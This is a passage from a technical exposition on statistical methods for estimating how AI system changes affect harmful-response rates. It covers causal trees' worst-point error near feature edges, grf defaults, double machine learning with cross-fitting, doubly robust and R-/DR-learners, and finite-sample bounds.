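*Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, a 2025 paper that Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu revised in June 2026, examines single trees that are free to make unbalanced splits. The setting is as easy as possible. The version that answers each prompt is chosen at random, so there is no confounding, and the effect is the same for every prompt, so the tree has no differences to find. The features are continuous and independent of each other, and the noise is well behaved and unrelated to them. The running example fits this setting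 if we add prompt length as a feature that doesn't affect the results and let the tree split only on prompt length.

Even here, the error at the worst-estimated point can shrink extremely slowly. Let $M_n$ be the size of the error at that point. Cattaneo and colleagues prove that, for any $b$ between 0 and 1, a tree without honest splitting satisfies

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} P\left(M_n\ge c\,r_n\right)\ge q\,b, \qquad r_n=n^{-b/2}\sqrt{\log\log n},$$

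for some positive numbers $c$ and $q$ that do not depend on $n$. For a group fixed in advance, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, which corresponds to $b=1$. The theorem allows $b$ to be as close to zero as we like, although the share of samples it covers also falls with $b$.

For ordinary regression trees, which an evaluator could grow on the paired differences, they give $c$ as $\sqrt2$ times the standard deviation of the outcome and $q$ as $1/e$. The running example has 2,000 prompts and a true effect of 5 points. If the limit already held at this sample size, then with $b = 1/2$ the tree's estimate would be wrong by at least 9 points for some prompt lengths in at least 18% of samples.

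These errors arise because trees often split very close to the edge of a feature's range. Suppose the tree uses 1,000 prompts to choose its splits, and the shortest prompt happens to change from harmful to safe. Splitting off that one prompt creates a group with an estimated effect of −100 points, compared with −4.9 for the other 999. This split scores 0.000999 × 95.1² = 9.0, more than twice the 4.0 for the spurious weapons split in the previous section.

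Such accidents are common. In the running example, 9% of prompts change in one direction or the other, so at least one of the shortest and longest prompts will have changed in about 17% of samples. If the tree can also split on a toxicity score and one more continuous feature, there are six edges instead of two, and a prompt at one or more of them will have changed in 43% of samples.

When there are no real differences, every possible cut has roughly the same expected score. But moving a cut from 500 prompts to 510 hardly changes either group, while moving it from 1 prompt to 10 makes the small group almost entirely new. There are therefore many more separate chances for a high score near the edges. Cattaneo and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the smaller group after the first split holds at most $n^b$ prompts with probability at least $b/e$. With $b = 1/2$, at least 18% of trees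 begin by cutting off a group no larger than $\sqrt n$, which is 1,000 prompts out of a million, or 0.1% of the data. Later splits can only divide this small group further.

### Why honest splitting helps so little

Cattaneo and colleagues prove almost the same theorem for honest trees. The rate is the same except that it lacks the factor $\sqrt{\log\log n}$, which is about 1.4 for a thousand prompts and 1.6 for a million.

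Honest splitting removes the exaggeration that the factor measures, but it doesn't make the group any larger. In the example with the shortest prompt, an average of about one prompt from the estimation half would be short enough to fall in the same leaf, and half the time there would be none. With one prompt, the estimated effect can only be −100, 0 or +100 points. This estimate is unbiased, but its standard error is about 30 points.

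### Why the average error stays small

In the same setting, the average squared error over all prompts shrinks quickly. For an honest tree with at most $K$ levels of splits, Cattaneo and colleagues show that

$$E\left[\int|\hat\tau(x)-\tau|^2\,dF(x)\right]\le C\,\frac{2^K\log^5 n}{n},$$

where the integral averages over the population of prompts. Without honest splitting, the bound has slightly different logarithmic terms. Like the result for the worst point, it describes how the error shrinks and gives no useful number for a small evaluation. At 2,000 prompts, $\log^5 n/n$ is already about 13, whereas the squared error of an effect between −1 and 1 can never exceed 4.

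The two theorems are compatible because tiny leaves contain few prompts. A leaf with $m$ of the $n$ estimation prompts has a squared standard error of $\sigma^2/m$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the paired differences, but it contains only about $m/n$ of the population. Its contribution to the average squared error is therefore $\sigma^2/n$, whatever its size. With 1,000 estimation prompts in the running example:

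| Prompts in the leaf | Share of all prompts | Standard error in the leaf (points) | Contribution to average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 1.3 | 0.875 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.0 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 1% | 9.4 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 29.6 | 0.875 |

A tree that divides the prompts in half and a tree that cuts off a single prompt would have the same average squared error, 1.75, or a typical error of 1.3 points. Evaluators usually judge a predictive model by its average error on held-out data, which would not distinguish the two trees, so they should also look at how many estimation prompts each leaf contains.

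Cattaneo and colleagues illustrate the problem with 2,000 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 observations, two features and a true effect of zero everywhere. They measured the typical error at each point of the feature space for trees with one to five levels. The error was smallest in the centre, grew towards the edges, and was larger for deeper trees. Honest trees showed the same pattern.

They then repeated the exercise with records from a randomised study of the US Job Training Partnership Act, which offered employment services to disadvantaged adults and young people in 16 areas. Unlike the simulated features, the real ones included many repeated values, such as identical earnings before the programme. The researchers kept the outcomes and treatments fixed and shuffled the features among participants within each treatment arm, so the features no longer predicted anything. Errors were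 again largest where participants were sparse, with and without honest splitting. This suggests that the problem does not depend on perfectly continuous features, although shuffling removed any real differences in effects that the original data may have contained.

### Balance rules and their price

The obvious remedy is to forbid very uneven splits, as Wager and Athey's balance condition does. Their positive result is consistent with the negative one because the two theorems describe different algorithms.

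A minimum leaf size also limits the error, but a fixed minimum does not make the error shrink as data accumulate. Cattaneo and colleagues note that causalTree, a package for growing single causal trees, requires at least two responses from each version in a leaf by default, while its example code uses a minimum of 20. If each prompt in the running example went to one version at random, the standard error in the smallest allowed leaf would be 26 points with a minimum of two and 8 points with a minimum of 20.

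These rules can make estimates less accurate when effects differ between prompts. Suppose a system change affects only the shortest 1% of prompts. An unrestricted tree could isolate them with one split. A tree that must leave at least 20% of the group on each side would need at least three splits on length, and at each step it might split on an irrelevant feature instead. If the tree stops before isolating these prompts, it averages them with others that the change doesn't affect, which biases the estimate.

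Cattaneo and colleagues also repeat the statistician Hemant Ishwaran's argument for uneven splits. When a tree splits on an irrelevant feature, an uneven split keeps most of the data together, so the tree can still find the relevant feature afterwards. A forced even split leaves only half the data on each branch.

For evaluations with a few thousand prompts, this drawback seems acceptable. The shortest 1% of 2,000 prompts is 20 prompts, and even if a paired design used all of them, the standard error of the estimated effect would be 6.6 points. Even if a tree could isolate this group, the estimate would be too imprecise to be of much use unless the effect were very large. An evaluator who suspects that the change affects very short prompts differently would do better to write more of them.

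### What the grf software does by default

The causal forest function in version 2.6.1 of grf, the package by Athey and colleagues, dates from March 2026 and applies a moderate balance rule. Its main defaults are:

| Setting | Default | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `alpha` | 0.05 | Each side of a split keeps at least 5% of the group |
| `min.node.size` | 5 | Target for the minimum number of responses in a leaf |
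| `imbalance.penalty` | 0 | No further penalty for uneven splits |
| `sample.fraction` | 0.5 | Each tree uses half of the data |
| `honesty` | TRUE | Half of each tree's data chooses the splits |
| `num.trees` | 2,000 | Number of trees in the forest |

According to the grf-labs software guide, causal forests apply the minimum leaf size to each version separately. The 5% rule measures a group's size by how much the choice of version varies within it, so a group in which one version gave nearly all the responses counts as small. With 2,000 prompts assigned by coin flip, each tree would use about 500 to choose its splits, and the first split would leave roughly 25 or more on each side. Later splits can produce much smaller groups because the 5% is a share of the group being split. Leaves can also fall below the minimum size when grf refills them with prompts from the estimation half, and grf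 prunes any left empty.

These defaults do not quite meet the theorem's conditions. Wager and Athey require the subsample's share of the data to shrink toward zero as $n$ grows, while grf uses half of the data at every sample size. The looser balance rule also weakens the guarantee, since the minimum $\beta$ for two features rises from 0.935 to 0.992 when $\alpha$ is 0.05 instead of 0.2. An evaluator can raise `alpha` to just under 0.25 and set a larger minimum leaf size, and both seem sensible for reporting effects for particular kinds of prompt.

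### Whether forests share the problem

Cattaneo and colleagues' lower bound applies to single trees. It does not show that a forest has the same weakness.

We have good reason to expect forests to do better. The trees in Wager and Athey's theorem are very noisy, because their leaves hold only a few responses however large the sample becomes. The forest still converges to the true effect because each tree uses a different subsample and places $x$ in a different leaf, so much of the noise averages out. Small leaves alone therefore do not make a forest inaccurate. It is unclear whether this averaging works equally well when there is no limit on how uneven the trees' splits can be. Cattaneo and colleagues describe the theory of confidence intervals for such forests as an open problem.

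Forests also have difficulty at the edges of a feature's range, where all the neighbouring prompts lie on one side. Averaging over them pulls the estimate towards the effect for prompts further inside the range, which is one reason Wager and Athey's forest flattened the peak in the corner. A forest's estimates for the longest or most toxic prompts are therefore likely to be less reliable than its estimates for typical ones.

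### Which features of prompts are affected

The lower bound assumes continuous features, so it is relevant when a tree can split on prompt length, a toxicity score or the coordinates of an *embedding* (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning). It does not apply directly to the running example's four languages and five harm categories. A tree that splits only on these can't create a leaf smaller than one combination of language and category, which contains 100 of the 2,000 prompts, or about 50 after honest splitting. A rare language could still produce a tiny group, but the evaluator would see this by counting the prompts in each group before growing any tree.

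Wager and Athey's theorem also assumes continuous features, so it does not strictly cover categorical features such as language and harm category. With 20 groups that each contain many prompts, the evaluator can estimate the effect in each group, and can compute exact confidence intervals if the groups were fixed in advance. Forests are more useful when there are too many combinations of features to estimate the effect in each one.

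The effect of a system change may not vary smoothly with a continuous feature. If the new version has a filter that reads only the first 4,000 characters of a prompt, the effect could jump at that length, and a forest would blur the jump. Embeddings are a harder case because they have so many coordinates. With 768, a common size, the minimum $\beta$ is 0.9998, and reducing the standard error by just 1% at the guaranteed rate would take about $10^{48}$ times as many prompts. A forest on embeddings might still predict well, but the theorem offers almost no support for its confidence intervals. Reducing the embedding to a few meaningful features beforehand would make the guarantee less weak.

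Safety evaluations often focus on prompts at the extremes of these features. The most abusive requests have the highest toxicity scores, and some attacks on safety training rely on extremely long prompts. A single tree is least reliable for these prompts, and its average error does not show this. If the evaluator cares about the most toxic 5% of prompts, it is safer to define that group before looking at the results. In the running example, the group would contain 100 prompts, and its estimated effect would have a standard error of 3 points.

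## Orthogonal scores and cross-fitting

Honest splitting deals with the search for groups, but not with the other problem from the first section, the errors of flexible models that adjust for which prompts went to which version. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) presents double machine learning, a general method for making this adjustment less sensitive to such errors. It combines an orthogonal score with cross-fitting.

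### How a model's error reaches the estimate

The adjustment relies on several *nuisance functions*, which the evaluator has to estimate on the way to the effect:

- $\mu_1(x)$ and $\mu_0(x)$, the expected scores under the new and old versions for prompts with features $x$
- $m(x)=E[Y\mid X=x]$, the expected score in the logs, whichever version answered
- $e(x)$, the propensity

The obvious approach is to train one model on the new version's responses and another on the old version's, predict both scores for every prompt, and average the differences:

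$$\hat\tau_{\text{plug-in}}=\frac1n\sum_i\left[\hat\mu_1(X_i)-\hat\mu_0(X_i)\right].$$

The router from the first section sends 90% of hard prompts and 10% of easy ones to the new version. Flexible models avoid fitting noise by pulling their predictions towards an average, a technique called *regularisation*. Suppose the model for each version pulls its predictions halfway towards the average rate in its own training logs, 8.2% for the new version and 3.6% for the old.

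| Harmful rate | Hard prompts | Easy prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version, true | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| New version, predicted | 8.6% | 4.6% | 6.6% |
| Old version, true | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Old version, predicted | 10.8% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| **True effect (points)** | −9 | −1 | −5 |
| **Plug-in estimate (points)** | −2.2 | +1.8 | −0.2 |

The estimated average effect almost disappears, and the system change appears to backfire on easy prompts. Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, warn that regularising two models separately can make them differ even where the treatment has no effect, especially when they are trained on samples of different sizes.

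The bias is proportional to the models' error. If they pulled their predictions only a tenth of the way, the estimate would be −4.0. Larger logs allow less regularisation, but Chernozhukov and colleagues explain that the resulting bias generally shrinks more slowly than the standard error. Coverage therefore gets worse as data accumulate.

### Regressing residuals on residuals

One remedy uses a transformation that the econometrician Peter Robinson published in 1988. Assume for now that the effect is the same number $\tau$ for every prompt. Then

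$$Y=\mu_0(X)+\tau W+\varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero for any given features and version. Averaging over the two versions gives $m(X)=\mu_0(X)+\tau e(X)$, and subtracting this from the first equation gives

$$Y-m(X)=\tau\,\bigl(W-e(X)\bigr)+\varepsilon.$$

The effect is now the slope of a regression of outcome residuals on treatment residuals:

$$\hat\tau=\frac{\sum_i (W_i-\hat e(X_i))(Y_i-\hat m(X_i))}{\sum_i (W_i-\hat e(X_i))^2}.$$

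The method is "double" because it makes two predictions, one of the score and one of which version answered. In the router's logs, the treatment residual for a hard prompt is +0.1 if the new version answered and −0.9 if the old one did. These residuals average zero among hard prompts and also among easy ones. An error in $\hat m$ that is the same for all hard prompts therefore cancels out.

Write $\Delta_m=\hat m-m$ and $\Delta_e=\hat e-e$ for the errors of the two models. In a large sample, the bias of the slope is

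$$\frac{E[\Delta_e\Delta_m]-\tau E[\Delta_e^2]}{E[(W-e(X))^2]+E[\Delta_e^2]}.$$

Each term in the numerator multiplies the outcome model's prediction error by the propensity model's. Suppose the outcome model's predictions are again pulled halfway towards the average, so that it predicts 7.9% for hard prompts and 3.9% for easy ones, when the logged rates are 9.9% and 1.9%. With the correct propensities, the slope is still exactly −5 points. If the propensity model is also wrong, and gives 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the slope is −2.5 points.

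If the effect differs between prompts, the slope is an average of the effects weighted by $e(x)(1-e(x))$. Hard and easy prompts happen to have equal weight under this router. If it sent half of the easy prompts to the new version instead of a tenth, easy prompts would have almost three times the weight of hard ones. The slope would then be −3.1 points even with perfect nuisance functions, although the true average effect is −5.

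### The doubly robust score

The second remedy does not require the effect to be constant. It begins with the plug-in estimate and uses the observed responses to correct the models' errors:

$$\psi_i=\hat\mu_1(X_i)-\hat\mu_0(X_i)+\frac{W_i\,(Y_i-\hat\mu_1(X_i))}{\hat e(X_i)}-\frac{(1-W_i)(Y_i-\hat\mu_0(X_i))}{1-\hat e(X_i)}.$$

The estimate is the average of $\psi_i$ over all prompts. Dividing by the propensity makes up for the responses that are missing from the logs. The old version answered only one hard prompt in ten, so each of its responses to a hard prompt counts ten times.

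With the correct propensities, the correction fixes the plug-in estimates in the table above. For hard prompts, the model for the new version predicts 0.4 points too low and the model for the old version predicts 7.2 points too low. The correction is therefore 0.4 − 7.2 = −6.8, which changes the plug-in estimate from −2.2 to −9. For easy prompts, the correction is −2.8, which changes the estimate from +1.8 to −1.

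If the propensities are also wrong, the expected error among prompts with features $x$ is

$$E[\psi\mid X=x]-\tau(x)=(\hat e-e)\left[\frac{\hat\mu_1-\mu_1}{\hat e}+\frac{\hat\mu_0-\mu_0}{1-\hat e}\right],$$

where every function takes its value at $x$. This is zero if the propensity is right or if both outcome models are right, which is why statisticians call the score *doubly robust*.

Suppose half of every kind of prompt goes to each version, and the harmful rate is 5% for the new version and 10% for the old one. The propensity model gives 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the outcome model predicts 15% for the new version instead of 5%. Both errors are 0.1, so their product is 0.01. Dividing by 0.6 gives the orthogonal estimate a bias of 0.017, or 1.7 points, whereas the plug-in estimate is off by 10 points and has the wrong sign. The table shows how the bias falls as both errors shrink, and how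 the coverage of a 95% interval from 2,000 logged prompts changes.

| Error in each nuisance function | Plug-in bias (points) | Doubly robust bias (points) | Coverage of doubly robust interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 1.7 | about 76% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.5 | about 93% |
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.1 | about 95% |

A bias of order 0.01 matters in safety evaluations, where the effects themselves are often only a few hundredths. Dividing by the propensity can also magnify the product. In the router's logs, the half-pulled outcome models combined with propensities of 0.8 and 0.2 give an estimate of −2.2 points, less than half the true effect. Some recent methods estimate the weights in the correction directly instead of inverting an estimated propensity. *Debiased Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and Fang, 2026) extends this approach to a broader class of problems.

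Both remedies use an *orthogonal* score. Let $\eta_0$ stand for the true nuisance functions and $\eta$ for an estimate of them. A score $\psi(\tau,\eta)$, written so that its expected value is zero at the truth, is orthogonal if

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}E\bigl[\psi(\tau,\;\eta_0+\lambda(\eta-\eta_0))\bigr]\Big|_{\lambda=0}=0.$$

Here $\lambda$ scales the error. The plug-in bias is proportional to $\lambda$, so it has a nonzero slope at $\lambda = 0$, while a product of two errors is proportional to $\lambda^2$, which has zero slope there.

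Moderately accurate models can therefore be good enough. If the errors of the outcome and propensity models both shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, their product shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$ and eventually becomes negligible next to the standard error. For the doubly robust score, Chernozhukov and colleagues require only the product to shrink this fast, so an accurate propensity model can make up for a poor outcome model. The residual regression also requires the propensity error itself to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, because its bias contains the square of that error.

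A rate of $n^{-1/4}$ is slow (halving the error takes 16 times as much data), but a model may still fail to reach it. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, point out that no known method reaches this rate when a nuisance function depends on many features and has no simplifying structure. They add that many existing guarantees do not cover standard software with its default settings. Both limits are relevant to an evaluator who adjusts for the full text of a prompt.

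### Cross-fitting

An orthogonal score doesn't protect against a model that has fitted the noise in the same responses used to correct its predictions. In the extreme case, a model that has memorised every score in the logs has residuals of zero, so the doubly robust correction vanishes and the estimate depends on the model's predictions for the missing responses.

Overfitting can bias the effect estimate even when the model is very accurate. Chernozhukov and colleagues construct an outcome model that shifts each prediction a small fraction of the way towards the observed outcome. Its error shrinks almost as fast as $n^{-1/2}$, but the bias it causes still grows relative to the standard error.

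*Cross-fitting* prevents this by computing every score with models that never saw that prompt. With 2,000 logged prompts and five folds, the procedure is:

1. Divide the prompts at random into five folds of 400.
2. Set one fold aside and fit $\hat\mu_1$, $\hat\mu_0$ and $\hat e$ on the other 1,600 prompts.
3. Use these models to compute $\psi_i$ for the 400 prompts in the fold set aside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other folds.
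5. Average all 2,000 scores. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{2000}$.

The last step treats the estimated nuisance functions as known. Under the conditions above, this is valid in large samples because errors in estimating them have no first-order effect on the result. Prompts that depend on each other, such as translations of one request, should stay in the same fold.

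Ahrens and colleagues tested the two ingredients on simulated data based on 9,915 US households. They estimated how eligibility for a 401(k), a retirement savings plan, affects a household's financial assets, using random forests for the nuisance functions. The true average effect was about $6,889.

| Estimator | Orthogonal score | Cross-fitting | Average bias | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
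| Outcome models only | No | Yes | \$595 | 83% |
| Propensity weights only | No | Yes | \$756 | 85% |
| Doubly robust | Yes | No | \$142 | 91% |
| Doubly robust | Yes | Yes | \$47 | 94.5% |

The comparison gives the first two estimators an advantage, because their intervals use the true spread of the estimates across simulations, which a real analyst would not know. Most of the improvement here comes from orthogonality. Overfitting was the main problem in another simulation, which had 1,000 observations and 200 *instruments* (variables that influence the treatment but affect the outcome only through it). With an orthogonal score and boosted trees, none of the 95% intervals contained the true value without cross-fitting, compared with 95.9% when cross-fitting was used.

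The random division into folds adds some noise to the estimate. In a study of hospital admission and medical spending, Ahrens and colleagues repeated the division five times for a comparison of 404 people. The estimates ranged from \$3,204 to \$3,486, a gap of about 30% of a standard error. They recommend repeating the procedure and reporting the median estimate, with a standard error that includes this variation.

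Cross-fitting resembles honest splitting, but it protects against a different error.

| | Honest splitting | Cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from one part of the data | The groups | The nuisance functions |
| Computed on the rest | The effect in each group | Each prompt's score |
| Error it prevents | Exaggerated effects in groups chosen for their extreme results | Bias from models that have fitted noise |

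An evaluator may need both cross-fitting and honest splitting. Suppose a coin flip sends each of the 2,000 prompts to one version, and the evaluator computes cross-fitted scores and then picks the most improved of the 20 groups. Each group's estimate has a standard error of 5.2 points, so if the true fall is 5 points in every group, the chosen group would show an average fall of about 15. Honest splitting avoids this bias by using separate halves of the prompts to choose the groups and estimate their effects. But if the evaluator fits the outcome model on all the prompts before splitting them, the model has already used the outcomes in the estimation half.

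### When cross-fitting is unnecessary

Older theory avoided cross-fitting by restricting the nuisance functions to fairly simple classes, which excludes most machine learning methods. Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern (2022), in *Debiased Machine Learning without Sample-Splitting for Stable Estimators*, replace this restriction with a condition on the learning algorithm. Swapping one training observation for a fresh one must change the relevant terms of the score by an amount that shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$. They prove that averages of many models meet this condition if each model is trained on a random subsample whose size grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. The nuisance estimates must still converge faster than $n^{-1/4}$.

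Without cross-fitting, the evaluator can train the models on all the data, which can help in small samples. However, $\sqrt{2000}$ is only about 45, and a forest does not satisfy the subsampling condition at any sample size if each tree uses half of the data, as in grf's default settings. Cross-fitting is the safer choice for most evaluations, and with five folds each model still trains on 80% of the prompts.

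### Choosing the prediction models

Double machine learning works with any prediction method, but the choice of method can change the estimate. Ahrens and colleagues show this with 258,352 task postings from Amazon's online labour market MTurk, which resemble prompts more than most economic data do. They estimated how a task's payment affects the time it takes to fill, with embeddings of each task's text as part of the adjustment.

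Twelve prediction methods gave estimates from −3.9 to 2.1. The most extreme estimates came from neural networks that predicted poorly, and their standard errors were above 3, so they were too imprecise to be strong evidence of disagreement. But three random forests gave estimates between −0.18 and −0.19, while three versions of XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence, gave −0.04 to −0.06. XGBoost explained about 86% of the variation in filling times on held-out data, compared with 12% for the random forests.

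Cross-fitting already produces these held-out predictions, so an evaluator can use them to compare several methods, combine the best ones and report how much the estimate depends on the choice of method. High predictive accuracy doesn't prove that the adjustment is adequate, because a model can predict well even when the logs omit a confounder.

### From the average to conditional effects

The *R-learner*, which Nie and Wager introduced, turns the residual equation into a way of learning the whole function $\tau(x)$. It chooses the function that minimises

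$$\frac1n\sum_i\Bigl[\bigl(Y_i-\hat m^{(-i)}(X_i)\bigr)-\bigl(W_i-\hat e^{(-i)}(X_i)\bigr)\tau(X_i)\Bigr]^2+\Lambda(\tau).$$

The superscript $(-i)$ marks predictions from models trained without prompt $i$, and $\Lambda$ penalises complicated functions. Any method that minimises a squared loss can do this step. If $\tau(x)$ is constant and there is no penalty, the solution is the regression slope given earlier.

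*Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) gives an equivalent form, a regression of $(Y-\hat m)/(W-\hat e)$ on the features with weights $(W-\hat e)^2$. The weights reduce the influence of extreme values. In the router's logs, a harmful response to a hard prompt has a target of +901 points and a weight of 0.01 if it came from the new version, and a target of −100 points and a weight of 0.81 if it came from the old version.

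For penalised kernel regression, Nie and Wager prove a *quasi-oracle* bound. If the errors of $\hat m$ and $\hat e$ both shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the error bound for $\hat\tau$ matches the best available bound for an analyst who knows $m$ and $e$ exactly. The bound depends on the complexity of the effect, not of the harmful rates. This is useful for system changes, because a new instruction might have a fairly uniform effect even if the harmful rate varies in complicated ways from prompt to prompt.

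The *DR-learner* uses the doubly robust score $\psi_i$ as a *pseudo-outcome*, a stand-in for the unobserved effect on each prompt, and regresses it on the features. *A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings* (2026) describes a two-fold version that fits the nuisance functions on one fold, runs the regression on the other, and then swaps the folds.

Kennedy (2020), in *Towards optimal doubly robust estimation of heterogeneous causal effects*, bounds the DR-learner's error by the error of a regression that uses the true scores, plus a term involving the product of the propensity and outcome errors. The nuisance estimates can therefore converge at different rates, whereas Nie and Wager require both to converge faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Neither bound provides a confidence interval for the effect on a particular kind of prompt.

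The two learners also treat rare responses differently. In the DR-learner, a harmful response from the old version to a hard prompt has a pseudo-outcome of −829 points, because the score divides by a probability of 0.1. The R-learner is steadier for such prompts, but when it has to average over different kinds of prompt, it gives less weight to those with poor overlap. The DR-learner seems preferable when the evaluator knows the routing rule well and cares about all prompts equally. Averaging its scores $\psi_i$ over a group fixed in advance also estimates the effect in that group.

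### How a causal forest combines the two ideas

The original causal forest compares the mean scores of the two versions within each leaf. This works if the prompts in a leaf are similar enough. But if a leaf contains equal numbers of hard and easy prompts from the router's logs, the comparison is 8.2% against 3.6%, an apparent rise of 4.6 points that honest splitting does not correct.

Generalized random forests solve the problem by applying the residual regression locally. Athey and colleagues designed them for any quantity that solves an equation of the form "the expected score at $x$ is zero". For treatment effects, the procedure is:

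1. Fit ordinary regression forests for $m$ and $e$, and subtract their predictions from the outcomes and the version indicators. *Variable importance for causal forests* (2023) calls this step *local centering*.
2. Grow honest trees on the residuals, choosing splits that separate prompts with different effects.
3. For a prompt with features $x$, compute the forest weights $\alpha_i(x)$, which measure how often each logged prompt shares a leaf with it.
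4. Regress the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals using these weights:

$$\hat\tau(x)=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i(x)\,(W_i-\hat e^{(-i)}(X_i))(Y_i-\hat m^{(-i)}(X_i))}{\sum_i\alpha_i(x)\,(W_i-\hat e^{(-i)}(X_i))^2}.$$

The grf software also recentres the residuals within each weighted neighbourhood. In the mixed leaf, the residual regression gives the correct fall of 5 points.

The forest solves one weighted equation for each $x$ instead of averaging the answers from separate trees. Athey and colleagues explain that solutions to such equations are generally biased when the data are noisy, and that averaging them doesn't remove this bias. Pooling the prompts first gives the equation more data than each tree would have alone.

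A standard causal forest therefore uses both protections. Its trees are honest, and when grf centres the data, it predicts each prompt's outcome and version using only trees that were not trained on that prompt. Under conditions similar to those in Wager and Athey's theorem, Athey and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate at any one point $x$ is consistent and approximately normal in large samples.

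### When the propensity is known

If the evaluator decides by coin flip which version answers each prompt, the propensity is 0.5 and needs no model. Then $\hat e-e=0$, and the product in the bias formula vanishes whatever the outcome models predict. To see why, hold the outcome models fixed, which is legitimate because cross-fitting trained them on other prompts. Among prompts with features $x$, the new version answers a share $e(x)$, so

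$$E\left[\frac{W(Y-\hat\mu_1(x))}{e(x)}\,\Big|\,X=x\right]=\mu_1(x)-\hat\mu_1(x).$$

When the propensity is known, the correction term has mean $\mu_1(x) - \hat\mu_1(x)$ at each $x$, so adding it to $\hat\mu_1(x)$ gives exactly $\mu_1(x)$ on average. The same holds for the old version. A cross-fitted doubly robust estimate is therefore unbiased at any sample size, even with a very poor outcome model, as long as the prompts are independent. Chernozhukov and colleagues likewise find that with a known propensity the outcome model does not have to converge at any particular rate.

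The outcome model now only reduces variance. The table shows the options for 2,000 prompts, half hard and half easy, with a coin flip deciding the version.

| Prediction for each response | Expected estimate (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of harm | −5 | 2.23 |
| No chance of harm | −5 | 1.22 |
| Average rate for the version | −5 | 1.17 |
| True rate for hard or easy prompts | −5 | 1.14 |

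A bad outcome model can almost double the standard error, but a perfect one improves on the average rates only about as much as collecting 5% more prompts would. Most responses here are safe, even on hard prompts, so knowing each prompt's true rate of harmful responses removes little of the noise. Collecting the missing response to each prompt would help much more, cutting the standard error to 0.8 even if a prompt's two responses were related only through its difficulty. The evaluator could then average the paired differences without a propensity or outcome model.

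Simple weighting is therefore often adequate in an experiment. *Evaluating AI and Machine Learning Algorithms for Causal Inference* (Imai, 2026) uses inverse propensity weights without an outcome model for experimental data when choosing whom to treat, and the doubly robust score for observational data. An outcome model helps more if the outcome is predictable, as a graded severity score might be. The same applies to conditional effects. *Treatment Heterogeneity for Survival Outcomes* (2022) notes that when the propensity is 0.5, subtracting a good outcome prediction makes the R-learner more stable.

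Even with random assignment, the adjustment is necessary if the assignment probabilities differ between prompts. Nie and Wager give the example of a study in which researchers assigned 59,264 of about 1.9 million people to receive a phone call encouraging them to vote, with probabilities that varied from person to person. The calls appear to have raised turnout by 4 percentage points if the analysis ignores these probabilities, but any effect must be smaller than 1 point if it accounts for them.

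## What a finite-sample guarantee says about one subgroup

Suppose the evaluator in the running example chose to study the group of Hindi weapons prompts before collecting data. The usual 95% interval for the group's 100 prompts runs from −10.8 to +0.8 points. Its actual coverage depends on how closely the estimate's error follows a normal curve when only about nine of the 100 prompts change.

An *asymptotic* result, such as Wager and Athey's theorem for forests, describes the limit as the sample grows and doesn't bound the error at 100 prompts. Other results bound the error at every sample size, but their constants are unknown or very large. An exact or *distribution-free* interval has at least 95% coverage at every sample size, whatever the distribution of the scores. Researchers call both of these last two kinds "finite-sample guarantees", but only an exact interval is certain to give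 the evaluator usable coverage. All three kinds of result assume that the prompts are independent draws from the target population.

### A bound for double machine learning

Chernozhukov, Newey and Singh (2021), in *A Simple and General Debiased Machine Learning Theorem with Finite Sample Guarantees*, prove a bound for cross-fitted estimates based on orthogonal scores. It covers the doubly robust estimate $\hat\tau$ of an average effect $\tau$, with any prediction models. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the doubly robust score when the nuisance functions are exactly right, and let $\kappa^3$ be the average cube of that score's absolute distance from its mean. Then, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$,

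$$\sup_z\left|P\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,(\hat\tau-\tau)}{\sigma}\le z\right)-\Phi(z)\right|\;\le\;0.4748\left(\frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\right)^3\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi}}+\epsilon,$$

$$\Delta=\frac{3L}{\epsilon\,\sigma}\left[(\sqrt{\bar Q}+\bar\alpha)\,r_\mu+\bar\sigma\,r_\alpha+\sqrt n\,r_\mu r_\alpha\right].$$

The left side is the largest gap between the distribution of the estimate's error, measured in standard errors, and the standard normal distribution $\Phi$. A 95% interval can miss in either direction, so its coverage is at least 95% minus twice the right side.

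The first term on the right is the *Berry–Esseen bound*, a classical upper limit on the error of the normal approximation for an average of $n$ independent values. It is larger when a few extreme values account for most of the variation, as when the results for most prompts don't change.

The term $\Delta$ measures the damage from the nuisance functions. Here $L$ is the number of folds, $r_\mu$ is the typical (root mean squared) error of the outcome model, and $r_\alpha$ is the typical error of the weights that the doubly robust score gives to responses. For a response from the new version, the weight is one divided by the propensity. The three parts in brackets are:

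- *Errors in the outcome model.* Large weights magnify these. The constant $\bar\alpha$ is the largest true weight, and $\bar Q$ limits how much an error can grow when the score subtracts one version's prediction from the other's.
- *Errors in the weights.* These matter more when the outcomes are noisy, and $\bar\sigma$ is an upper limit on that noise.
- *The product of the two errors.* This is the bias that remains after orthogonality has removed the first-order effect of each error.

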